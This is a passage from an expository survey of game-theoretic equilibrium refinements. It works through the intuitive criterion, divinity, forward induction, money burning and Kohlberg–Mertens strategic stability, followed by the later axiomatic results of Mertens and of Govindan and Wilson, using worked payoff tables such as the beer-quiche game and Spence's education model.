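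In the quiche equilibrium, however, that belief is strange, because the wimp already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, whatever the receiver does. The surly type gets 2 and could get 3. If the receiver sees beer, she should therefore conclude that the sender is surly and leave him alone. The surly type can count on this, so he switches to beer and the equilibrium fails. The beer equilibrium survives the same reasoning because only the wimp could gain by switching to quiche, so the receiver is right to fight anyone who does.

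Cho and Kreps motivated the inference by imagining that the sender gives a speech as he deviates. He could point out that he is drinking beer, which a wimp would have had no reason to do.

This is the intuitive criterion. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, state it exactly. Let u\*(t) be the payoff of type t in the equilibrium, and u(t, s, a) his payoff if he sends signal s and the receiver replies with a. For any set K of types, let BR(K, s) contain every reply to s, including mixed ones, that is best for the receiver under some belief confined to K. With T as the set of all types, the types that could only lose by sending s are

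B(s) = {t : u(t, s, a) < u\*(t) for every a in BR(T, s)}.

The equilibrium fails the criterion if there is a signal s and a type t\* outside B(s) such that

u(t\*, s, a) > u\*(t\*) for every a in BR(T∖B(s), s).

In words, once the receiver rules out the types that could only lose by deviating, some remaining type is sure to gain. In the quiche equilibrium, B(beer) contains only the wimp, so the receiver infers that a sender who chooses beer is surly. The receiver's one best reply to a surly sender is not to fight, which gives the surly type 3 instead of 2.

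### Divinity, D1 and D2

The intuitive criterion does not restrict beliefs after a deviation from which every type could gain. For such cases, Banks and Sobel (1987) proposed a stronger restriction, divine equilibrium, in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*. *Signaling Games* (Banks 1986), a thesis whose first chapter is joint work with Sobel, illustrates it with a lawsuit. A defendant knows whether he was negligent, and the plaintiff thinks the two possibilities equally likely. He offers her a low settlement of 3 or a high one of 5. If she refuses, a court discovers the truth. If he was negligent, he loses 11 and she receives 5. If he was innocent, he loses 6 in costs and she receives nothing.

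In one equilibrium, both types of defendant offer 5 and the plaintiff accepts, but she would refuse an offer of 3. Refusing makes sense only if she thinks a defendant who offers 3 is negligent with probability at least 3/5, since a trial against a negligent defendant is worth 5 to her. The intuitive criterion permits this belief because either type would gain if she accepted the low offer.

But a low offer is riskier for the negligent defendant. Suppose the plaintiff accepts it with probability x. The innocent defendant expects −3x − 6(1 − x), which is at least −5 if x is 1/3 or more. The negligent one expects −3x − 11(1 − x), which reaches −5 only if x is 3/4 or more. So whenever the negligent defendant is willing to try the low offer, the innocent one strictly prefers to. Banks and Sobel conclude that a low offer should not make the plaintiff think negligence more likely than before. She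 then expects at most 2.5 from a trial, so she accepts the offer of 3 and the equilibrium fails.

To define divinity in general, Banks and Sobel consider each reply that a sender might expect. Types that would gain from deviating do so, types that would lose do not, and types that would break even may do either. The receiver's permitted beliefs are those that Bayes' rule can produce from this behavior, together with averages of them. They then repeat the procedure, allowing senders to expect only replies that are best under the permitted beliefs.

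The D1 test goes further by giving the less eager type probability zero. In the lawsuit, the plaintiff must be certain that a low offer comes from an innocent defendant. D2 can exclude a type even when no single other type is always more eager. A game from Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, of the same MIT course, shows the difference. A firm of high, medium or low quality can pass, which gives it 0, or hire a worker, who wants to match her effort to its quality. The firm's payoffs are:

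| Firm's quality | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| **Medium** | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| **Low** | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium every firm passes, because the worker would take an offer as a sign of low quality and make low effort. If she made high effort with probability 1/5 and low effort otherwise, the low-quality firm would break even, the high-quality firm would gain 1.6 and the medium-quality firm would lose 1.6. If she chose medium or low effort with equal probability, the low-quality firm would still break even, but the medium-quality firm would gain 1 and the high-quality firm would lose 0.5. D1 allows the worker to believe that an offer comes from the low-quality firm, because neither of the better firms gains in both cases, but D2 rules this belief out, because at least one of them gains whenever the low-quality firm gains or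 breaks even.

| Test | What the receiver must believe about who deviated |
|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | Any belief is permitted in a signalling game |
| Intuitive criterion | Not a type that would lose under every reply that is best for some belief |
| Divinity | If one type strictly gains whenever another gains or breaks even, the first has not become less likely relative to the second |
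| D1 | In that situation, certainly not the second type |
| D2 | Not a type for which, whenever it gains or breaks even, some other type strictly gains, even if that other type varies with the reply |

Every finite signalling game has an equilibrium that passes all these tests, as Wolitzky notes, drawing on results by Kohlberg and Mertens and by Cho and Kreps. Theorists could therefore keep adding restrictions without ruling out every equilibrium. For almost all payoffs, an equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion in these games also lacks strategic stability, Kohlberg and Mertens's requirement that a set of equilibria survive every small perturbation of the strategies. This justified the tests without relying on the speeches, but only for people who accepted stability.

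The tests also work only when a signal's direct effect on the sender's payoff differs between types. If messages have no direct effect on payoffs, a receiver can interpret an unexpected message just as she does a familiar one, so the intuitive criterion excludes no sequential equilibrium. Joseph Farrell proposed that a receiver should believe a new message if the types it describes, and no others, would gain if the receiver believed it. Kreps and Sobel point out that some games have no equilibrium that passes his test.

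### Does the receiver's inference settle?

All these tests compare the sender's payoff from deviating with the payoff from conforming. Game theorists credit the economist Joseph Stiglitz with the objection that this comparison may undermine itself. If receivers draw conclusions from a deviation, they should also draw conclusions from its absence, which changes the payoff from conforming.

Michael Spence's model of education shows how serious this can be. In the version Wolitzky presents, a worker of productivity θ chooses an amount of education s, and employers pay a wage equal to his expected productivity. His payoff is the wage minus s/θ, so education costs a more productive worker less, but it does not raise his productivity. Suppose that 99% of workers have productivity 2 and the rest have productivity 1. If nobody gets any education, everyone earns 1.99.

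This outcome fails the intuitive criterion. At s = 0.015, a less productive worker would get at most 2 − 0.015 = 1.985, which is below 1.99. A productive one would get 2 − 0.0075 = 1.9925 if employers recognised him. Employers should therefore pay 2 to anyone with this much education, so productive workers will choose that much education.

But once they do, employers should infer that workers with no education are the less productive ones, and pay them 1. Those workers would then get the education too, since 1.985 is much better than 1. If everyone gets it, employers learn nothing from it and return to paying 1.99. The productive workers end up with 1.9825, less than they had at the start, so if they foresee this, they have no reason to deviate.

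In the equilibrium that survives the criterion, less productive workers get no education and earn 1. Productive workers choose s = 1, just enough to deter imitation, and end up with 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Both types would prefer the pooling equilibrium. In the corresponding result for used cars, even if 99% of cars are good, their owners must offer long warranties because of the other 1%. Kreps and Sobel regard this as perhaps the least appealing feature of the theory. With three or more types of worker, the intuitive criterion no longer selects the separating equilibrium, but D1 does.

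The same objection has little force in the beer-quiche game, so this best-known example makes the criterion look safer than it is. After the surly type switches to beer, the receiver will fight anyone who eats quiche, so the wimp switches to beer as well. When both types choose beer, the receiver still faces a surly sender 90% of the time, so she does not fight. The surly type gets 3, more than he got from quiche, so he still gains from deviating after everyone has adjusted.

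Defenders can reply that the tests were meant only to check whether an equilibrium would hold if everyone took it for granted. Kreps and Sobel acknowledge the criticism that nobody can take the payoffs of a suspect equilibrium for granted, and they defend the tests by appealing to their link with stability. But the theorem behind that link assumes finitely many signals, and education in Spence's model can take any value.

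In 1993, George Mailath and two colleagues proposed changing the inference itself, so that a receiver should read an unexpected signal, where possible, as an attempt to move to another equilibrium that the senders prefer. In cases like the education example, their test selects pooling. From Stiglitz's objection, Wolitzky draws the broader lesson that if players can explain their deviations, the game should include those explanations and the resulting inferences.

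More recent models don't rely on speeches. Tommaso Denti assumes that observing the signal lowers the receiver's payoff. In the beer-quiche game, the surly type then always drinks beer, and as that loss approaches zero, the wimp almost always does too. The model therefore supports Cho and Kreps's choice of equilibrium without using their argument, although the two approaches disagree in some other games. Drew Fudenberg and coauthors derive refinements from models in which populations of players learn over time. Senders sometimes try each signal, and receivers learn which types send it.

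### Burning money

Doubts also arose about how many steps of forward induction players should take. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, studied games in which a player can deliberately incur a cost before play begins. In Wolitzky's example, Player 1 can first burn 2.5 units of payoff in full view of Player 2. They then play this game:

| | Left | Right |
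|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Down** | 4, 0 | 6, 9 |

Player 1 prefers the equilibrium at Up with Left, and Player 2 prefers the one at Down with Right. The reasoning has four steps:

1. If Player 1 burns and plays Down, he gets at most 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. Playing Down without burning gives him at least 4, so he would never burn and then play Down.
2. If he burns, Player 2 should therefore expect Up and play Left. Burning thus gives him 9 − 2.5 = 6.5.
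3. Playing Down without burning gives him at most 6, so he would never do that either.
4. If he does not burn, Player 2 should therefore expect Up and play Left, and he gets 9.

Player 1 gets his favourite outcome without burning any money, merely because he could have. Ben-Porath and Dekel found this surprising. They also showed that the advantage is fragile, because when all players can burn money, an opponent can answer one player's signal with a counter-signal.

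The conclusion conflicts with the second step. Player 1 now expects 9 if he does not burn, so burning to get 6.5 would be a mistake. Yet the argument began by treating burning as a rational choice. If Player 2 sees him burn, she has evidence against the reasoning she was supposed to use to predict his next move.

Formally, the argument repeatedly deletes weakly dominated strategies, and in some games the result depends on the order of deletion. Hillas and Kohlberg trace this problem to a hidden assumption that players consider a strategy deleted in a later round far more likely than one deleted earlier. In their view, the well-founded procedure is to delete weakly dominated strategies once, then delete strictly dominated ones for as many rounds as necessary. This procedure does not produce the money-burning result. The first round removes only burning followed by Down. It then becomes weakly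 dominated for Player 2 to play Right after Player 1 burns, but not strictly dominated, because Player 2's reply to burning makes no difference if Player 1 does not burn, so the procedure stops there.

### Van Damme's requirement

In 1989 van Damme argued that the existing definitions were too weak even for some games with an outside option. Suppose a player can take the option or enter a game that has exactly one equilibrium giving him more. Van Damme held that the only plausible outcome, in two-person games without special coincidences in the payoffs, is that he enters and both play that equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss his example:

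| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **In, then Up** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **In, then Down** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

The game after In has three equilibria. Up with Left gives Player 1 a payoff of 3, and two mixed equilibria give him 1.5 each. Only the first is better for him than staying out, so by van Damme's requirement he should go in and play Up. But some strategically stable sets of equilibria also include Out, so they violate the requirement.

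Hillas and Kohlberg defend the stable sets. Suppose Player 2 plans to play Left with probability 1/3 and Centre with probability 2/3. Player 1 then gets 2 from Out, 2 from going in and playing Down, and only 1 from going in and playing Up. If he unexpectedly goes in, she has no reason to be convinced that he will play Up. If the probabilities were reversed, Up would tie with Out instead. Player 1 may stay out because he is unsure which of these probabilities she will use, and if he goes in, she may be unsure whether he plans to play Up or Down.

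They add that van Damme asked which outcomes are plausible, while they ask which are self-enforcing. An outcome might be self-enforcing even if most people would expect a different one. But they concede that a fuller answer would need a clearer account of what it means for a set of equilibria to be a solution.

### Where the intuitions divided

All these tests assume that a surprising move is deliberate and that whoever made it could have hoped to gain from it. The inference is most secure in the first outside-option game, where it depends only on the rules. Out guarantees Player 1 a payoff of 2, and going in to play Down can never give him more than 1. Intuitions divided once the inference also depended on what the deviating player expected others to think. In van Damme's game, Player 1 could hope to gain from Down if he expected Centre. In the education example, the less productive worker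 forgoes a wage of 1.99 only if employers go on paying it.

Divinity depends on expectations in another way. The innocent defendant gains from a low offer under more of the plaintiff's possible replies, but this makes him the likelier deviator only if both types expect the same reply. Banks acknowledges that their expectations might differ. Battigalli and Catonini (2022), in *The Epistemic Spirit of Divinity*, modelled a receiver who believes the sender's expectations do not depend on his type, and obtained a concept weaker than divine equilibrium.

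New tests continued to appear, and some favored different outcomes. Cai, Riley and Ye (2006), in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, designed a test partly to avoid selecting separating equilibria where these make no sense. Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, gave a new argument for the separating outcome that D1 selects in a class of games like Spence's. Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson also published a general definition of forward induction in 2009. Zheng (2017), in *Strong Forward Induction*, found that their definition still allowed players to consider a dominated strategy more likely than the strategies that dominate it, and proposed a stronger one.

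## Can one solution satisfy every reasonable requirement?

Before 1986, theorists usually designed a refinement to capture one line of reasoning and tested it on examples, about which their intuitions differed. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, worked in the opposite direction. They listed properties that any account of self-enforcing play should have, and then looked for a definition that had all of them. Five properties are central:

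| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Existence | Every finite game has at least one solution |
| Admissibility | Players never use weakly dominated strategies |
| Iterated dominance | Deleting a dominated strategy does not upset the solution, even if this is done repeatedly |
| Backward induction | The solution fits rational choices from every point of the tree onward, including points that play never reaches |
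| Invariance | The solution is the same for all equivalent descriptions of a game |

Invariance requires a solution to depend only on the game's reduced normal form, which is what remains after deleting all redundant strategies. A pure strategy is redundant if it gives everyone the same payoffs as some mixture of other strategies. For example, suppose Player 1 receives a button that tosses a coin to choose between two of his existing strategies. Pressing the button is a redundant strategy because he could toss the coin himself.

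Kohlberg and Mertens took this requirement from the theory of individual decisions, in which a rational choice does not depend on how the options are presented. *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2004) cites a 1952 theorem that makes the requirement harder to reject. The theorem shows that four elementary rearrangements are enough to turn any game tree without chance moves into any other with the same normal form. Anyone who thinks two such trees deserve different solutions must therefore explain which of the four rearrangements should matter to a rational player.

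None of the earlier refinements met the whole list, as Hillas and Kohlberg point out:

| Concept | Admissibility | Backward induction | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect in the normal form | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sequential | No | Yes | No |
| Perfect in the tree | No | Yes | No |
| Quasi-perfect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proper | Yes | Yes | No |

Proper equilibrium comes close, but adding a redundant strategy can change it.

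### Two conflicts between the requirements

The failures might have meant only that nobody had found the right definition yet. Kohlberg and Mertens showed that the problem was deeper, because no rule that picks single equilibria can meet all the requirements. Admissibility and iterated dominance conflict in a game with the same structure as one of theirs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
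| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Top strictly dominates both Middle and Bottom, so Player 1 plays Top, and by iterated dominance the solution should survive the deletion of either of the other rows. Deleting Bottom makes Left weakly dominate Right, which leaves Top with Left as the only admissible equilibrium. Deleting Middle instead makes Right weakly dominate Left, which leaves only Top with Right, so no single equilibrium survives both deletions. Player 1 gets 2 in one case and 1 in the other, even though the difference depends entirely on rows he would never play.

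Backward induction and invariance conflict in this game, also from Kohlberg and Mertens:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| **Middle** | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |

We now add a redundant strategy Y, which amounts to playing Top with probability α and Middle with probability 1 − α, where 0 < α < 1. In the tree, Player 1 first chooses between Top and going on. If he goes on, he chooses Middle, Bottom or Y. After Y, a chance move ends the game with probability α, giving Top's payoffs, and otherwise play continues as if he had chosen Middle. If play reaches Player 2, she chooses Left or Right without knowing which path led to her.

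Everything after Player 1 goes on is a subgame, so backward induction requires an equilibrium there. Let q be the probability that Player 2 plays Left. Player 1's expected payoffs are:

- from Middle: 4q − 2
- from Bottom: 2 − 4q
- from Y: α + (1 − α)(4q − 2)

Player 2 loses whatever Player 1 gains, so she chooses q to make the largest of these as small as possible. At q = 1/2, Middle and Bottom both give 0, but Y gives α. She therefore lowers q until Y and Bottom give the same payoff, which happens at

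q = (4 − 3α) / (8 − 4α).

Going on then gives Player 1 an expected payoff of α/(2 − α), which is less than 1, so he chooses Top at the start. The tree has exactly one sequential equilibrium for each α, but Player 2's plan in it depends on α. She plays Left with probability 5/12 if α is 1/2, and with probability 1/3 if α is 4/5.

All these trees have the same reduced normal form, so invariance requires them to have the same solution. But backward induction requires a different equilibrium for each tree.

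### Sets of equilibria as solutions

Kohlberg and Mertens concluded that a solution must be a set of equilibria, so the requirements apply to the set as a whole. The set must contain a backward induction equilibrium for every tree with the same reduced normal form. It must also contain a solution of any smaller game formed by deleting a dominated strategy. In the second example, the set of equilibria in which Player 1 plays Top and Player 2 plays Left with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 meets both requirements. The set consists of all the game's Nash equilibria, each with payoffs of (1, −1).

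Kohlberg and Mertens considered this a minor departure from tradition, because the sets shrink to single points for almost all payoffs in the normal form. But a tree usually produces ties in its normal form. If Player 1 can end the game at once, he gets the same payoff from doing so whatever Player 2 plans. The sets therefore matter most in the games for which theorists had invented refinements. For almost all payoffs in a given tree, the equilibria in one connected set lead to the same outcome. The theory can therefore still predict what will happen, though it may not determine what players would do off the equilibrium path.

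Hillas and Kohlberg defend this gap with an example. Player 1 can stop, with payoffs (3, 3), or continue. Player 2 can then end the game with payoffs (4, 1) or return the move to Player 1, who chooses between (0, 0) and (2, 2). By backward induction, Player 1 would choose (2, 2) at the end, so Player 2 would return the move, and Player 1 should stop at the start. The only stable set contains this equilibrium and every other equilibrium in which Player 1 stops and Player 2 plans to end the game with probability 1/2 or less.

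Hillas and Kohlberg argue that backward induction only needs to show that a rational Player 1 stops. If he continues, Player 2 can no longer assume that he is rational, and Hillas and Kohlberg see no compelling reason for her to expect any particular next move. It is enough for her plan to give him no incentive to continue. This gives up part of what Selten wanted, since his original complaint about Nash equilibrium concerned such plans for parts of the game tree that are never reached.

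The loss can be large. Mertens found a game in which players see all earlier moves and only one equilibrium is subgame perfect, yet the only stable set contains every admissible equilibrium. Adding players can also cause difficulty. If a third player's best choice depends on what Player 2 planned to do at a point that play never reaches, the solution doesn't determine what the third player should do, even though he affects nobody else's payoff. Hillas and Kohlberg interpret a set as expressing the players' remaining uncertainty about each other, but they call their understanding incomplete and say they cannot make the interpretation formal.

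### From hyperstable to stable sets

Allowing solutions to be sets let Kohlberg and Mertens seek robustness to every small perturbation of the game, which single equilibria had failed to provide. They proved that when the available strategies are fixed and the payoffs vary, the set of all games paired with their equilibria has the same shape, up to continuous deformation, as the space of games. It follows that every game has at least one connected set of equilibria such that, after any small enough change in payoffs, the new game has an equilibrium near that set.

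They used this result to define three kinds of set, which *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2006) summarizes. Each set must be closed, have no smaller closed subset with the same property, and keep the property when someone adds redundant strategies to the game.

A hyperstable set survives all small changes in payoffs. It can include equilibria with weakly dominated strategies, because such a change can make a dominated strategy worth playing.

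Fully stable sets have to survive fewer perturbations. These perturbations restrict each player to a region of mixed strategies in which every pure strategy has positive probability. The region can have any shape with flat sides as long as it almost fills the original space. Every fully stable set contains a proper equilibrium, so it satisfies backward induction in every game tree with the same normal form. But it can include weakly dominated strategies.

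To obtain admissibility, Kohlberg and Mertens further restricted the kinds of perturbation they considered. Their third kind of set, the stable set, has to survive only trembles, which give each pure strategy a small minimum probability. This became the best-known definition, but it does not guarantee backward induction. Faruk Gul found a game with a stable set that leads to a different outcome from the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium.

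Stable sets also often consist of separate pieces, as in the first conflict game. Player 1 nearly always plays Top, so Player 2's best choice depends on which mistake he makes more often. Left is best for her if he slips to Middle more often than to Bottom, and Right is best if he slips to Bottom more often. If the two slips are equally likely, Left and Right are equally good. The two equilibria Top with Left and Top with Right therefore cover every tremble. A stable set is by definition the smallest set that does this, so it contains only these two equilibria and leaves out all those between them, in which Player 2 mixes.

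### How Hillas and Mertens repaired the definition

Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, instead required the set to be robust to perturbations of the best-reply correspondence, the rule that lists each player's best replies to every combination of the others' strategies. He aimed to satisfy all of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements, but later acknowledged, in a work with Kohlberg, that the definition had a problem with invariance and that his proof about forward induction contained an error. *On the Relation Among Some Definitions of Strategic Stability* (2001) supplies correct proofs of some of his results and shows that his condition is weaker than Mertens's conditions.

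Philip Reny suggested another repair in unpublished work, and Hillas discovered it independently. It allowed slightly more perturbations than Kohlberg and Mertens's trembles, restoring backward induction while keeping admissibility. However, the solution could change depending on whether two agents who never both move in the same play of the game counted as one player or two.

Mertens kept the original trembles but made the condition for surviving them stricter. He set out the new definition in *Stable Equilibria* (Mertens, 1989) and its second part, published in 1991. We can picture his condition by treating each small tremble as a point on a floor. The equilibria of the game with that tremble sit above the point, and the equilibria for all the trembles together form a surface. Kohlberg and Mertens required only that the part of this surface near the chosen set cover all of the floor around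 the point that represents no tremble.

A sheet can cover a floor in a way that is easy to undo. If it crosses the floor and folds back to the edge where it started, it covers every point, but someone could slide it back to that edge without tearing it. If a single flat sheet is fastened all the way round, though, nobody can clear it from the floor without tearing or unfastening it. Mertens accepted only coverings that no continuous deformation can undo while the edges stay in place.

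This condition restores backward induction. If the covering cannot be undone, any continuous rule that assigns a new tremble to each point on the surface must assign at least one point the tremble directly below it. If the rule also makes worse mistakes much less likely than lesser ones, the players' mistakes at that point satisfy Myerson's definition of a proper equilibrium. The set must therefore contain a proper equilibrium, and with it a backward induction equilibrium for every tree with that normal form. According to Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, this matching fails in the examples of stable sets that lack a sequential equilibrium.

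Adding duplicate strategies could still change the results of this form of the condition. Mertens therefore used a stricter version from algebraic topology. Roughly, each equilibrium above a typical tremble counts as plus or minus one, depending on how the surface is oriented there, and the total must be the same non-zero number for all typical trembles. He also required the relevant part of the surface to be connected. In the first conflict game, this adds all of Player 2's mixtures between Left and Right to the solution, because the surface above trembles with equally likely slips joins the two pieces.

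Hillas and Kohlberg report that Mertens's definition meets all the requirements they discuss, including some that were not on the original list. One requirement is that if two groups play unrelated games in different rooms, a solution of the combined game consists of a solution of each. But Mertens provided a family of definitions rather than a single one, because theorists can count the equilibria with ordinary numbers or with arithmetic modulo a prime number.

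### Deriving forward induction from a redundant strategy

The requirements also throw new light on the disputed inferences about a player's earlier moves. In the outside-option game, Hillas and Kohlberg reach the forward induction result without asking Player 2 to interpret Player 1's move. They add a strategy, here called Mix, that stays out with probability 3/4 and goes in and plays Up with probability 1/4:

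| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **In, then Up** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **In, then Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| **Mix** | 2.5, 4 | 1.5, 3.75 |

Mix is redundant, so by invariance the new game must have the same solution as the old one. One tree for the new game lets Player 1 first choose between Out and going on. If he goes on, he chooses Up, Down or Mix, and Player 2 chooses without seeing which. After Mix, a chance move gives the payoffs from Out three times in four. Backward induction in the subgame takes three steps:

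1. Mix gives Player 1 more than Down whatever Player 2 does, since 2.5 is more than 0 and 1.5 is more than 1. He never plays Down.
2. Player 2 gets more from Left than from Right against Up (1 instead of 0) and against Mix (4 instead of 3.75). She plays Left.
3. Against Left, Up gives Player 1 4 and Mix gives him 2.5. He plays Up.

The subgame has no other equilibrium, so Player 1 goes on and gets 4 instead of 2. The exact probabilities in Mix don't matter to the argument as long as Player 1 stays out more than half the time, because Mix then beats Down.

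This is a strong argument against theorists who accept backward induction and invariance but doubt forward induction. They can resist it by giving up invariance. In the original tree, a player who has gone in cannot return to Out, but in the new tree he can go on and still end up with the payoffs from Out. Someone who believes, as Selten did, that the order of decisions contains real information can deny that the two trees are the same problem.

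The extra strategy also shows why properness does not satisfy invariance. The proper equilibrium that keeps Player 1 out depends on Down being the mistake that loses him the least. When Mix is available, it loses him less than Down does, so properness requires it to be much more likely than Down. Left then becomes Player 2's best reply, and the equilibrium is no longer proper.

Hillas and Kohlberg found that invariance and backward induction together gave the results of forward induction in every example they examined. In *On Forward Induction*, Govindan and Wilson (2009) proved a general version for almost all payoffs in two-player games. If every game with the same reduced normal form as the original game has a sequential equilibrium with a given outcome, that outcome satisfies their definition of forward induction.

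### Govindan and Wilson's axioms

Mertens had shown that a definition could satisfy the requirements, but others might have satisfied them too. To show that the search had a natural end, theorists needed to prove that the requirements imply stability. Kohlberg and Mertens had not felt ready to attempt this. Govindan and Wilson proved it in a series of papers, which are the best argument that the refinement programme converged.

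Their 2006 theorem assumes invariance and strong backward induction. Strong backward induction requires that, for every way of introducing trembles into the tree, the solution include a quasi-perfect equilibrium that those trembles support. Any solution that satisfies both is stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense, except that it need not be a smallest such set. A sceptic could object that strong backward induction assumes much of the conclusion, since it already requires robustness to every tremble.

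Govindan and Wilson (2012), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two-Player Games*, answered this objection by using weaker assumptions:

- All equilibria in a solution use undominated strategies.
- Each solution contains at least one quasi-perfect equilibrium.
- Embedding the game in a larger one does not change the solutions, provided that the original players' options and payoffs stay the same whatever anyone else does.

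Govindan and Wilson proved that in two-player games, for almost all payoffs, every solution that meets their assumptions is a stable set as Mertens defined it. None of those assumptions involves topology or robustness to every tremble. Mertens had chosen his condition so that stable sets would have a list of desired properties, and Govindan and Wilson derived it from principles that many theorists already accepted.

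Their 2025 paper extends the approach to any finite number of players. It keeps the assumption about quasi-perfect equilibrium and requires that adding irrelevant strategies or players leave the solutions unchanged. The conclusion is slightly weaker, because each solution must contain a stable set but need not be one. Even so, for almost all payoffs in a given game tree, only stable outcomes can be solutions.

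The results do not cover games with special coincidences in the payoffs, which are common in applied work. They also do not lead to a single prediction. In a coordination game, each equilibrium in which either player would lose by deviating alone is a stable set on its own, so choosing between these equilibria remains a separate problem. The results also assume invariance, so theorists who reject it need not accept the conclusion.

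Even for those who accept invariance, the choice of solution depends on its exact form. Govindan and Wilson's 2025 paper shows that a stronger version leads to essentiality, a rival to stability. Essentiality selects the connected groups of equilibria whose index, a whole number assigned to each group, is not zero. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* by Pahl and Pimienta (2024) illustrates the index with an entry game that has the same structure as the outside-option game. An equilibrium in which every deviation strictly lowers the deviator's payoff has index +1, and the indices of all the groups must add up to +1. The equilibrium in which Player 1 goes in and the players reach his favourite outcome is of this kind. The only other group, in which he stays out, must therefore have index 0, so essentiality excludes it.

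Here essentiality agrees with forward induction and stability, but it disagrees with stability in van Damme's game with three columns. As before, the equilibrium in which Player 1 goes in and plays Up has index +1, so the group in which he stays out has index 0 and essentiality rejects it, as van Damme wished. But that group contains two separate stable sets. Hillas and Kohlberg suggest that these would have indices of +1 and −1 if theorists could count them separately, and they see no good reason to reject an outcome because the numbers cancel. Govindan and Wilson also prefer stability, mainly because essentiality can allow weakly dominated strategies. The choice between the two concepts therefore depends on which requirements one judges to be fundamental.

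### A theorem against discarding any equilibrium

Other reasonable-looking requirements would rule out refinement altogether. Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, considered solution concepts with three properties:

- **One-person rationality:** In a game with only one player, the solution is to maximise that player's payoff.
- **Consistency:** If some players commit to their part of a solution, the strategies of the remaining players are a solution of the smaller game between them.
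- **Non-emptiness:** Every game in the class under study has a solution.

Norde and his colleagues proved that no concept with these properties can discard any Nash equilibria. The theorem covers finite games with mixed strategies. It also covers games with continuous, concave payoffs in which each player's strategy set is compact and convex, such as an interval that includes its endpoints. They call any rule that discards equilibria a selection, so their result applies to refinements as well as to rules that choose exactly one equilibrium.

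Consistency sounds natural because a player who knows what the others will do faces an ordinary decision. But in the threat game, it removes the possibility that Player 1 passes, which is what makes Player 2's plan to play Right unreasonable. Once he has committed to Take, she gets 5 from either Left or Right, so her plan looks harmless. Refinements exclude it by considering what would happen if he passed. Anyone who finds that reasoning convincing should therefore reject consistency. Govindan and Wilson's embedding assumption may look similar, but it concerns outsiders whose choices don't affect the original players, while consistency removes players whose choices do affect the players who remain.

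### Stability in applied work

Few economists use stability to select equilibria, even if they accept the arguments for it. Dilmé (2023), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, attributes this mainly to the difficulty of finding stable sets. To show directly that a set is stable, a theorist must find a nearby equilibrium for every possible small tremble and then prove that no smaller set has this property. Ruling out all the alternatives is usually impractical too, because there are so many. Looking for a single stable outcome is simpler, but some games have none. Ordinary modelling choices, such as a constant discount factor or signals that don't affect payoffs, can create the ties that allow this.

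Researchers agree that stability is hard to check. Govindan and Wilson call checking it in applications "a forbidding task", and suggest narrowing the candidates with invariance, iterated dominance and forward induction, then testing the rest against a few well-chosen perturbations. Pahl and Pimienta describe hyperstability as "highly intractable" because its definition refers to every game that can be made by adding redundant strategies. They proved that in two-player game trees, for almost all payoffs, the hyperstable groups of equilibria are exactly those with a non-zero index. Theorists can often calculate the index from the original game alone.

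In some games, repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies leaves a single combination of strategies. Koriyama and Núñez (2013) found in *Hybrid Procedures* that its outcome is the unique stable one if, roughly, whenever one player is indifferent between two strategies, everyone else is too. Without this condition, the surviving outcome may not even come from a proper equilibrium. The first conflict game violates the condition because, when Player 1 plays Top, Player 2 is indifferent between Left and Right but Player 1 is not.

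Dilmé proposes relaxing the definition. An outcome is sequentially stable if, for every sufficiently small tremble, the perturbed game has a near-equilibrium with almost the same outcome. In a near-equilibrium, each player's deliberate choices at every information set are almost as good as the best available. Every finite game has at least one sequentially stable outcome, and every such outcome comes from a sequential equilibrium.

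The beer-quiche game shows how the test works. Suppose both types eat quiche, but the surly type drinks beer by mistake with probability 1/n and the wimp with probability 1/n². As n grows, the receiver becomes almost certain that a beer drinker is surly, so she doesn't fight him, and the surly type would rather have beer. She might still fight if the wimp often drank beer on purpose, but he won't, because he gets almost 3 from quiche and at most 2 from beer. The quiche outcome therefore fails the test.

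The beer outcome passes the test for every tremble. If mistakes alone would make a quiche eater at least 50% likely to be a wimp, the receiver fights anyone who eats quiche. Otherwise, the wimp can deliberately eat quiche just often enough to make her indifferent between fighting and not fighting. If she then fights quiche eaters half the time, he gets 2 from either breakfast and has no reason to eat quiche more often.

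In signalling games, sequentially stable outcomes pass the intuitive criterion, D1 and D2, and for almost all payoffs they are the same as the stable outcomes. But sequential stability guarantees only a weak form of invariance, in which solutions stay the same when theorists draw simultaneous moves in a different order. It also does not satisfy admissibility. In Nash's game, both players receive 1 if both play a, and 0 otherwise. Playing b is almost as good as playing a against an opponent who plays a only by mistake, so the outcome in which both play b is sequentially stable even though a weakly dominates b.

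## Could a theory select exactly one equilibrium in every game?

Strategic stability does not settle which equilibrium to expect in a coordination game. In their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten tried to find the single rational prediction that Nash had wanted for every finite game.

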